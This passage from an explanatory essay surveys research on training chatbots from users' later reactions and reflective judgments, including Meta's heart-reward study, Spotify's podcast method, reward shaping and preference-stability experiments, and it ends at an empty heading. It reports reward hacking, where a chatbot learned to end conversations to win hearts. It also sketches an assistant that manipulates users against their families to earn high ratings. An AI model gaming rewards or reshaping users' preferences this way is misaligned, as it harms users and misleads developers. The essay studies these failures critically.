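Here $\pi$ is the model's probability, $x$ is the conversation up to the reply, $o$ is the user's next message, $y_i$ is a token (a word or part of a word) in the reply, and $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before it. Training makes a token more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. Given the complaint as a hint, the model would still start with "YES" but would be less likely to continue. If the probability of the token after "YES" fell from 0.6 to 0.1, its signal would be ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. The method assigns credit token by token, which a thumbs-down can't do. Researchers call it self-distillation because the model with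 the hint is the teacher for the model without it.

The researchers trained several small open models on about 14,000 real conversations, from a collection weighted toward those in which users complained or asked for changes. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. It got no worse at mathematics, coding or general knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 point on hard mathematics and coding questions. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the replies in these conversations halved its AlpacaEval score, so the gains must have come from the users' reactions. Training on randomly chosen conversations also raised Qwen3-8B's scores on both tests, but by less.

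The method also adapts quickly to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual replies, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adjusted to the new ones.

This speed is a drawback for reflective preferences because the method treats the user's next reaction as the true outcome. The angry user's next reaction may be "Good, but make it hurt more," and training on that message would teach the assistant to write the crueler version first. The researchers warn that the method can't tell harmless feedback from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behavior. They suggest adding principles to the hint to guide how the model interprets feedback. A developer could also add the user's stored second-order preference there, so that a demand for more cruelty would count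 for less from someone who has asked for help resisting that impulse.

### Thanks for a failure

A user's next message can also mislead because the user is being polite. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examined what happens when a small model learns from reactions every night for weeks. In most of the 127 simulated "lives", a model with 0.6 billion parameters did 30 shopping tasks a day in an imitation online shop. At night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes. It also took regular exams on other tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

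When its attempts were judged by the true outcome, the model rose from 13 to about 62 in a week and stayed there. When it judged its own attempts, it reached 55 by day 7 but dropped to 27 by day 14. Five lives lasted a year with a model that judged its own attempts and also saw the user's reactions, and they ended at an average of 5.

Kongsilp then used a separate model as the judge, which read only the request and the user's reaction. One version of the judge mistook politely giving up for approval. For example, when a shopper who had received nothing thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, the judge gave the attempt full marks. In three of the five lives with this judge, the assistant learned from one to three such attempts on the first night, its results fell to between 0 and 3 the next day, and it never recovered.

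A stricter judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five lives stayed near the true-outcome score for two weeks. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, though at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. The strict judge accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the true outcome, but Kongsilp could not establish that having so few lessons caused the decline.

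In a second setting, a customer-service test, the result was recorded in a database that customers couldn't see. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for changes it had never made, and the judge correctly read them as satisfied, so 80% of the accepted attempts were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed fell from 23% to 4%. When the model learned only from real successes, the share still fell, to 13%. About three quarters of its lessons in that case came from airline tasks, and it got worse at the other kinds.

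Across 97 of the shopping lives, the share of failures among the lessons correlated at −0.81 with the exam score on day 14. Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives cleaner evidence because every life starts from about the same level. Of the seven lives whose reaction-reading judge accepted a failure that night, six ended at 3 or below.

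The users were simulated, the models were tiny, and in the shop the models mostly just learned to complete a purchase. But the customer-service result applies to much personal advice. Someone who thanks an assistant for a draft before sending it doesn't yet know whether it will work, just as a customer who can't see the database doesn't know whether a request went through. Kongsilp suggests learning instead from later actions, such as returned goods and cancelled bookings, which don't depend on politeness.

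### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look a few turns further ahead by simulating them. Their reward for a reply is the average score of the conversations that could follow from it. In slightly simplified notation:

$$MR(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j}, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $m_j$ is the assistant's reply at turn $j$, $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation through that reply, $f$ is a possible continuation, and $g$ is the user's goal. The language model GPT-4o-mini plays the user to produce the continuations. The score $R^*$ adds task success to a model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length. Depending on the task, success means similarity to a reference article, code that passes its tests, or a correct answer in mathematics.

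In one of their cases, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code at once and guesses at details the user never mentioned, such as whether to drop common words. Another asks about those details first. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code because it looks more complete. But after two or three simulated turns, only the reply that asked questions has led to a correct program, so it earns the higher reward.

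Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask clarifying questions. The trained model passed 13% of the coding tests, compared with 11% for the instructed model, and solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 12.5%. They also had 201 people write a document with one of the assistants. They report that people were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the original and finished 10.4% sooner. One participant said the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but directly answered only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%.

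The method handles credit assignment well because it simulates separate futures for each reply while holding everything before that reply fixed. However, the outcome it measures occurs within the conversation. The hindsight simulation in the last section continues until the customer is home with the unopened television, whereas this method stops when the document is finished. If the user wanted a devastating message, an assistant that asked shrewd questions about the sister's weak points would score very well.

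### Early signs of a later outcome

Some outcomes happen only after a conversation ends, so even a long simulated conversation can't capture them. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort at Spotify to recommend podcasts that people would still be playing two months later. The researchers defined the true outcome as the number of days on which a listener plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it. A system that waits 60 days for this number has no data on how new shows perform.

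Zhang and colleagues used each day's listening as it came in, rather than waiting the full 60 days for the outcome. From older shows with complete records, they estimated how listening on each day relates to listening on the others. For a new show, the system starts with a prediction based on those older shows, then updates it daily and tracks how uncertain it still is. After ten days, the predictions were already fairly accurate. In simulations with real listening records, a system that only checked whether the listener returned the next day kept recommending worse shows throughout. The method still needs full 60-day records from earlier shows, because its advantage over waiting disappeared when the researchers replaced the estimates from those shows with uninformative starting values.

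Spotify ranks each show by the chance that a listener will try it, multiplied by the number of days they would then be expected to play it. A show that 10% of people try and then play for 3 days scores 0.3, while one that 5% try and play for 12 days scores 0.6.

The company tested the method for two months in an experiment with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison group's system was also optimized for 60-day listening, but was trained only on listeners whose 60 days were over. For recently released shows, the new method increased the days of listening per recommendation shown by more than 50%. Across all shows, the increase was 7%. Slightly fewer recommendations led anyone to try a show, so a developer who counted only first plays would have rejected the better system.

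An assistant's developer could use the same statistical method but would have less data to pool, because thousands of people hear the same podcast, while nobody else will receive the same reply about one user's sister. The developer would have to track something that recurs across conversations, such as a version of the model or its habit of asking for the other person's side first. The developer would also need a better measure of the outcome, since 60 days of listening shows that someone has formed a habit but not whether they are glad of it.

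Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used a proxy to train a chatbot directly. Users of Meta AI can put a heart on a reply, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the product. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for some differences in use, but the users who give hearts may be the ones who would have stayed anyway.

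Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to existing rewards for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. They then tried three versions on real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

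The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one in the training data, so the model learned to end conversations, sometimes in reply to a greeting. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where immediate approval is least reliable. The reward model was also bad at telling true answers from false ones.

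This approach assumes that hearts indicate retention and that retention indicates satisfaction, but the live test measured only hearts. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual replies, though they name retention as a future target.

### Dividing a late reward among the turns

If a developer collects the later outcome, they can divide the credit among replies with the help of a value model, which predicts the outcome from the conversation so far. The developer can reward a reply immediately if the prediction rises after it and penalize it if the prediction falls. Adding such intermediate rewards is called shaping, and it can teach the wrong behavior. In one early experiment, a simulated cyclist that received rewards for progress toward a goal learned to ride in circles, collecting rewards on every lap.

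Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor from the last section and $\Phi$, the potential, gives each state a number. For an assistant, the state is the conversation so far and $\Phi$ can be the value model's prediction. With this formula and no discounting, the cyclist loses as much by riding away from the goal as it gained by approaching.

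Suppose the final reward is 1 if the user and the sister are speaking two weeks later and 0 if they aren't. With $\gamma = 1$, a conversation of three replies might go like this:

| Assistant's reply | Prediction before | Prediction after | Final reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that the sister is selfish | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Asks how she sees the quarrel | 0.3 | 0.7 | – | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
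| Drafts a calm message | 0.7 | 0 (end) | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0.7 = 0.3 |

The developer now has a separate number for each reply, and the careless first reply gets a penalty even though the outcome was good. The three numbers add up to 0.5, the final reward minus the opening prediction, because the predictions in between cancel out. The assistant can't change the opening prediction, so conversations that start from the same point are still ranked by their outcomes. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this kind never changes which policy is best. They also proved that other kinds of added reward can change it unless the developer knows more about the task.

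The potential has to return to 0 at the end. Otherwise the assistant would keep what it had gained by making the conversation look more promising (here 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2), whether or not the sister ever rang. For the same reason, the guarantee depends on the final reward arriving. If most users ignore the follow-up and the developer trains on the value model's predictions alone, the value model becomes another proxy, and the assistant can learn to write whatever raises those predictions. Even if every outcome arrives, the guarantee doesn't cover how quickly the assistant learns, and a poor value model can slow learning.

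Shaping preserves the ranking set by the final reward, so it can't repair a badly chosen outcome. According to *Position*, shaping helps with credit assignment but not with specification, the choice of what to reward. Suppose the developer based the final reward on whether the sister gives way. The value model would learn that a well-chosen threat makes her more likely to do so, and the shaped reward would teach the assistant to find that threat in fewer turns.

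### Comparing whole conversations

A developer can also skip the value model and compare whole conversations by their outcomes. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, but it compares two conversations instead of two drafts, and the better outcome replaces the user's pick. *Position* describes this as the most resource-intensive kind of long-term signal, because someone has to gather outcomes for every conversation. As a less demanding option, it suggests scoring single replies for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement. This requires no waiting, but researchers would first have to check that these qualities predict the outcomes people care about.

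Comparing whole conversations leaves no predictions to exploit, but it gives every reply in the winning conversation the same credit. In the example above, calling the sister selfish would get as much credit as asking for her side. Useful replies appear more often in conversations that end well, so over enough conversations they get more credit overall, but this takes far more data than a good value model would need.

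Comparisons also have to account for how hard each case was. A quarrel over a borrowed coat will usually end better than one over an inheritance, whatever the assistant does. Shaping partly corrects for this by subtracting the outcome predicted at the start, so success in a hard case gets a larger reward than success in an easy one. A developer who compares whole conversations has to match them by difficulty first. With only a few hundred known outcomes, it makes more sense to use them to choose between versions of a model, and to train a value model once there are enough to test its predictions.

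### Rewards for the wrong thing

Return visits are the easiest late outcome to collect, since a company already has them in its logs. But a return visit is a revealed preference, just like a click, and waiting a week for it adds no reflection. Rewarding return visits would favor a user who comes back every day because they can no longer write to the sister without help over one who makes peace with her and stops needing advice. It could also strengthen the kind of attachment to warm chatbots that Kirk and colleagues found in their month-long trial. *Position* adds that revenue and retention targets favor continued use even when a person would be better off with less.

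Any proxy can also stop working once a model trains on it. The scores from Meta's reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot, but nobody had trained those versions to win hearts. After training for hearts, the chatbot won some of them with well-timed goodbyes, and the earlier link between hearts and retention may not hold for those hearts.

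Confounding, a more ordinary danger, arises when something else affects both what the assistant does and how things turn out. Suppose careful replies reconcile 50% of people after serious quarrels and 90% after minor ones, while breezy replies reconcile 30% and 80%. If there are 100 quarrels of each kind, and the assistant is careful in 90 of the serious ones but only 10 of the minor ones, careful replies succeed 54% of the time overall and breezy ones 75%. A developer who trained on these totals would teach the assistant to be breezy, even though careful replies work better for both kinds of quarrel, because the assistant used them mostly in the hardest cases. Later events add more noise. If a user and her sister fail to reconcile because the sister lost her job that week, training may penalize the assistant's reply.

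### Holdouts and refitted proxies

The best protection against confounding is a randomized holdout. The developer keeps a random group of users on the old model, gives everyone else the new one, and waits to measure the later outcome itself. Outside events such as inheritances and lost jobs will be about equally common in both groups, so a clear difference between them is probably due to the model. The holdout has to last as long as the outcome takes to appear. Spotify ran its first test for two months, then rolled the method out gradually to more users as another experiment.

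Detecting small effects on rare signals requires very large groups. Han and colleagues gave each version of the chatbot at least a million prompts, and the 9.7% increase in hearts was still only modestly significant (p = 0.034). Their calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Users can also affect each other's outcomes. Zhang and colleagues assume that recommendations to one listener don't affect what happens to another. That is reasonable for podcasts, but if a user messages their sister, and she asks the same assistant how to reply and gets the other version, the two groups are no longer separate.

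If the holdout shows that a proxy has failed, the developer has to refit it, which means re-estimating how well the early sign predicts the later outcome among people who have used the updated model. Spotify refits its models on a regular schedule. If hearts no longer predict retention among users of the new chatbot, the developer should stop rewarding hearts.

Keeping the weight on a proxy low also helps. At Meta, the lower weight produced about a third of the extra hearts and a quarter of the loss in helpfulness that the higher weight did, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes. They suggest that a future version could reward hearts only on replies that already score well for helpfulness.

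None of these checks can show that a developer chose the wrong outcome. A randomized test could show that people return more often to a model trained on return visits, but not whether returning more often is good for them. To find out, the developer could ask a random sample from each group, "Do you use the assistant more than you would like to?" If the group with more return visits also says yes more often, the reward is increasing use that people don't want.

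## Testing whether reflective judgments are stable and free of the assistant's influence

Even a careful follow-up form records only what a user says on one day to one set of questions. Suppose the user says, a week after the quarrel, that the assistant should have argued harder for the calm draft. Before training on this answer, a developer would want to know whether the user would repeat it on another day, whether they would give the same answer if the question were worded differently, and whether they would hold this view if the assistant hadn't talked them into it.

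An answer can be stable over time, consistent across wordings, or free of the assistant's influence without being all three. Some users condemn the cutting draft on Thursday and stand by it on Sunday. Others condemn it every day, but only if the word on the form is "cruel" rather than "honest". Others give the same answer on any day and in any wording because the assistant has spent a month telling them that their sister is toxic. Answers from the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and never regretted it would probably look very stable.

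### A test with four judgments

One experiment can measure both kinds of stability. A developer shows a user several pairs of responses. For each pair, the user first picks one at once, as in ordinary preference collection, then goes through some procedure for reflecting, such as an interview or a look at simulated results, and picks again. Two weeks later, the same user sees the same pairs without their earlier answers and does all of this a second time. The developer now has four judgments of each pair to compare:

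| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| First and second immediate choice | How stable immediate choices are |
| First and second reflective choice | How stable reflective choices are |
| Immediate and reflective choice on the same day | How often reflection changes the answer |
| First reflective choice and second immediate choice | Whether the effect of reflecting lasts |

A measured effect of reflection means little unless the developer also knows how often people's answers change without it. If 32% of answers change when people make the same quick choice twice, a developer who finds that 35% change after reflection has found almost no effect. The direction of the changes is also informative, because random changes tend to cancel out, whereas a real effect moves most answers the same way. In their shopping study, Liang and colleagues found a drop in ratings that was too large and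 one-sided to be noise.

The first reflection may influence the second immediate choice, so the developer also needs a group that makes only immediate choices on both days. People may also remember what they picked and pick it again to be consistent, which would make both kinds of judgment look more stable than they are. A longer gap between the two days, with other pairs mixed in, reduces this effect.

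To test the effect of wording, the developer can repeat half the questions word for word on the second day and reword the rest. Suppose 80% of answers stay the same with the original wording and 70% with the new wording. Then 30% of answers to the reworded questions changed, but 20% would have changed anyway, so rewording accounts for 10 percentage points. Detecting a difference of this size takes about 300 comparisons of each kind, and more if each person contributes many of them.

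Liang and colleagues collected immediate and hindsight ratings from the same people, but collected each kind only once, so their study shows that ratings changed but not that the later ratings were stable.

### How often people repeat an ordinary choice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured, on a small scale, how stable immediate choices are. Its 87 participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on stored information about the participant, and the other didn't. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

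A simple model turns this agreement rate into an error rate. Assume that a person has a settled preference in every pair, and that each judgment goes against it with probability $e$, regardless of which response they really prefer and what they answered last time. Two judgments agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

An error rate of 0.2 gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which matches the result. On these assumptions, about one judgment in five contradicts the person's own settled preference. If the developer asks three times and takes the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two of the three judgments are:

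$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104$$

So a majority of three would be wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority of five about 6%.

With 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 57% to 78%, which corresponds to an error rate from 32% down to 13%. The real uncertainty is larger because only ten people took part. Participants could also answer that the two responses were about the same. If some did so the second time, their weakened preferences count as disagreements in the 68% figure.

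The assumption that people have a settled preference in every pair matters even more. The same 68% agreement would result if people had firm preferences in 36% of the pairs and chose at random in the other 64%, since random choices agree half the time (0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68). Asking again would then waste money, because a majority of three random choices is still random. A third judgment couldn't show which account is right, because both predict that all three answers will match in 52% of cases.

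The strength of people's preferences is a better clue to whether they will make the same choice again. Participants who had called one response "much better" chose it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (74%), while those who had called it "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29 (59%), not far above chance. The researchers then tested their reward model only on strong preferences. Asking "how much better?" takes less effort than asking every question three times, and it lets researchers remove many of the least reliable answers.

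Random errors do limited damage to a reward model that serves everyone. If 73 users in 100 really prefer the cutting draft and each judgment has a 20% chance of error, about 64 will pick it. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.57, but the cutting draft still ranks higher. For a shared model, a developer with money for three judgments should therefore ask three users once each rather than one user three times. Asking the same user again is more useful for a personal setting such as "show me a calmer draft first", where one mistaken answer affects every later quarrel.

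### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Some errors are systematic, and some answers don't express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies decades of survey research to the ratings that developers train on. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

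The researchers looked for the same thing in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of responses from language models. They found 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical exchange with the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example of ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference to report | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" got 10, 50 and 100 |
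| Constructed preference: the person forms one on the spot from whatever seems relevant | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: something went wrong with the task | 4 | A response that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference that hasn't fully settled | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85 |

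Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the 57% they classed as non-attitudes is a share of inconsistent ratings, not of all ratings. A wider comparison gives some idea of how common inconsistency is. Of 683 pairs in which one person had rated identical or very similar exchanges in PRISM, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points. The researchers also sorted the inconsistent ratings partly by content. They treat a wildly varying rating as a non-attitude if the exchange gives people nothing to have an opinion about, so their finding that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content were non-attitudes is close to true by definition.

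Still, the difference between having no opinion and forming one on the spot matters for reflective training. The person who rated the answer about Kanye West may have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Reflection could help them weigh both thoughts and reach a steadier view. But nobody has a considered view of "Hi there!", and if a developer presses someone for one, they may make it up and then stick to it. The developer would get the same answer each time they repeated the question, but wouldn't learn anything about what the user wants. Reflective interviews should therefore let people say that they don't care.

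The evidence on rewording comes from PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. The researchers identified three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent in meaning. In 17% of 281 comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. But nobody rated the same wording twice, so there is no way to tell how many of these differences would have appeared without rewording. The four-judgment test avoids this problem by repeating some questions exactly.

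People who rated similar requests less consistently also rated them as less harmful, by 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the requests. Averaging over more people would not remove this error, because it leans in one direction. Part of the pattern may come from the rating scale, however, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers have not yet shown that excluding inconsistent people produces a better reward model.

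Consistency checks also can't detect when people understand a question differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently for years. To find this out, a developer has to ask people what they thought the question meant.

### Revising choices that conflict

Few studies have tested reflective judgments of AI responses in this way, but economists have studied for decades whether people change their choices when they think again. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. The students saw the same options several times in different forms. For example, one question showed a gamble in two stages, each with a 50% chance, and another showed it as a single gamble with a 25% chance. Among the 237 students who attended two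 sessions, 26% initially chose differently in these two forms.

The researchers then put such conflicting choices on one screen. They asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing in both, and let the student change one choice, both or neither. About half the time, they instead showed two choices that already agreed. The students revised 46% of the conflicting choices but only 1.9% of the others, so they weren't changing answers just because they had the chance. They may still have felt that the researchers wanted them to be consistent.

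The revisions made the students' choices more consistent. The share of possible inconsistencies that appeared in their choices fell from 22.4% to 8.4% by the end of the second session, two to four weeks after the first. The researchers estimate that random error in the choices fell by 70%. They found no systematic change in the students' average willingness to take risks, though that estimate is noisy.

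If reflection likewise only made ratings of assistants less noisy, it would do little to improve a shared reward model, because a developer could average out the noise by collecting more clicks. Reflection is most valuable when it changes the average judgment, as learning the facts did for the shoppers who had bought the wrong television.

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) made it easier to see which of their choices people considered mistakes by first asking them which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Selecting a rule meant letting it make a choice for them, with real money at stake. About 85% of participants wanted the sensible rules, and about 10% wanted the absurd opposites that the researchers had mixed in. Yet participants who wanted a rule broke it about as often as those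 who didn't want it.

When participants saw that they had broken a rule they wanted to follow, they could change the choice, give up the rule, or leave the conflict alone:

- In 47% of cases, they changed the choice to fit the rule.
- In 13%, they gave up the rule.
- In just over a third, they kept both.

In a shorter online version, people who did worse on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to change their choices to follow the rule. They may have made more mistakes that they were glad to correct, or they may have deferred more easily to the rule they were shown. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat this result as only suggestive.

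The 13% and the third who kept both matter for assistants because users may respond in the same ways. A user who wants help controlling their anger but also wants the cutting draft may, after seeing the conflict, decide that the general preference was wrong or choose to live with the contradiction. An interview that allowed only one response to the conflict would make people look more settled than they are.

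Neither experiment shows that revisions last. Benjamin and colleagues found a low rate of inconsistency only after a second round of revisions, so their result doesn't show whether people had kept their first revisions over the weeks in between. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment ended with the revisions, so it didn't test whether people kept them. Answers can also be consistent with each other on one day and still change later. A user could make all their views about the sister consistent on Sunday, then settle on a different consistent set the next Thursday.

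The way a researcher prompts reflection may also influence the judgments people reach. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching", because researchers present people with a principle or a contradiction and invite them to respond. On one point, the students resisted: even after several rounds of reconsideration, their choices were still affected by seeing what might have happened but didn't, which suggests that they weren't simply complying. But Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three other ways of finding choices that people could improve: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking how confident people are, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is clearly a mistake. The methods identified different choices and led to different conclusions about which attitudes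 to risk were legitimate. A developer who calls a judgment "reflective" should therefore say what procedure produced it, and should try at least two procedures.

### When the assistant changes what the user wants

A user's answer may be stable and still result from the assistant's influence. Suppose a group of users have all quarrelled with their sisters and want to be close to them again. After a month, the developer asks each user to rate how things turned out from 0 to 10. One assistant helps users make peace and succeeds 60% of the time. Users who make peace give a 10, and the others give a 0. Another assistant keeps telling users that their sisters are selfish and that the users are better off alone, and it convinces 90% of them. None of its users make peace, but those it convinced are pleased to be rid of their sisters and give a 10.

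| Assistant | Reconciled | Average score by original preferences | Average score by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps users make peace | 60% | 6 | 6 |
| Turns users against their sisters | 0% | 0 | 9 |

A developer who trained on the ratings from the end of the month would get the second assistant. This could happen without the assistant planning to manipulate anyone, because training strengthens whatever leads to high ratings, and changing what users want is sometimes easier than getting them what they originally wanted.

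Hindsight doesn't help here as it did in the television shop, because the user who no longer cares about their sister has already seen the result, thought about it for weeks, and likes it.

Micah Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical framework for this problem in 2024. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function stays fixed while the assistant changes the world. In their framework, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the user's current reward function is part of the world, so the assistant can change it too. Kanwal and Tran (2026) report in *Constructive Alignment* that Carroll and colleagues used the framework to show how each common training method favors the preferences people have at a particular time. Imitating people's behavior favors their early preferences, optimizing a feed for engagement favors their current ones, and RLHF favors the ones they have when they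 look back on an interaction. Training on later judgments instead of clicks therefore changes which preferences are favored, and gives the assistant more time to influence the judgment.

Carroll and colleagues also considered a very cautious rule, which accepts a way of acting only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function. Turning users against their sisters would fail because it is worse than doing nothing by the users' original preferences. Helping them make peace would also fail, since someone who had come to want distance would think it worse than doing nothing. Doing nothing always passes, so in practice the rule would often lead the assistant to do nothing.

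### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that assistants will influence people's preferences and ask how to limit that influence. They propose that an assistant improve users' well-being within several constraints, one of which is reflective endorsement. Let $\tau$ be the whole course of events, and $\theta_T$ the user's preferences at the end of it. The constraint is:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) < \varepsilon$$

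$D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how much the user, looking back, would prefer that things had gone differently in some readily available way. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ sets how much of this regret is acceptable. $D_{\text{refl}}$ formalizes the idea behind hindsight ratings and has the same weakness. If the assistant has turned a user against their sister, the user has no regrets and $D_{\text{refl}}$ is near zero, whereas a user who tried to make peace and failed may have many regrets.

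Other constraints are meant to close this gap. One, epistemic integrity, requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a user's preferences don't grow over time. It would rule out a false story that the sister had stolen money, but it covers only facts, and "she's toxic" is mostly a verdict on her character. Another constraint, bounded influence, compares the user's preferences under the assistant's policy $\pi$ with what they would be under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention:

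$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance, $B$ is a budget for total influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap allowed at any one time. Suppose the developer asks every week how much users want to see their sisters, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
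|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 66 | 60 | 52 | 45 |
| Baseline | 70 | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Gap | 4 | 8 | 14 | 20 |

The gaps add up to 46. With a budget of 30 and a maximum gap of 15, the assistant breaks both limits by the fourth week, even though every user may be satisfied.

The formulas don't capture everything they are supposed to. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, however slowly the gap opened. The budget counts a lasting change again in every period, so a single shift of 5 points would use up a budget of 30 in six weeks. And because the formula compares averages, a developer who applied it to a whole population could miss an assistant that pushed half its users toward their families and half away. Comparing the full spread of answers would be safer.

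The larger difficulty is choosing the baseline. Some users have sisters who do mistreat them, and an assistant that helps such a user recognize this has changed their preferences for the better. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences reflect harm, and suggest that for an AI tutor the right comparison might be a human tutor. Their paper is a theoretical sketch that leaves the measures, budgets and baselines open, and they don't test the proposal on anyone.

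### The form influences the answer too

Designers can also influence people's judgments through how they arrange the interaction, including how they ask for feedback. Kanwal and Tran's model separates this from what the assistant does. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested how much the arrangement matters. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. One route might collect more points right away while the other reflected better decisions overall, for example by heading for the destination.

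In one experiment, about 40 people in each of three groups judged routes. One group saw each route's points, another saw how far its moves fell short of the best possible, and a control group saw neither. Although nobody told participants to use these numbers, preferences in both groups that saw them shifted toward the displayed measure. Since everyone had learned the same scoring rules, the display probably changed how people applied their goals, not the goals themselves.

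Training people to judge by one measure or the other also had a clear effect, but changing only the question had a weaker one. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted preferences toward points collected right away. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved answers slightly in the intended direction, but with nine people in each group, the change could easily have been due to chance. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly shifted preferences toward a different one.

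Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because steering people to judge the way an algorithm assumes they do often produced a better learned reward. A developer could use the same approach to make raters consider consequences. But if a follow-up form shows "82% of users were glad they waited" beside the calm draft, a preference for that draft is no longer independent evidence that waiting was wise. People in the study judged routes on a grid rather than replies about a family, and the size of the effect on real ratings of assistants is unknown. The form should at least go through the same rewording test as the answers, and the assistant should have no control over what the form displays.

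### Which remedies would work?

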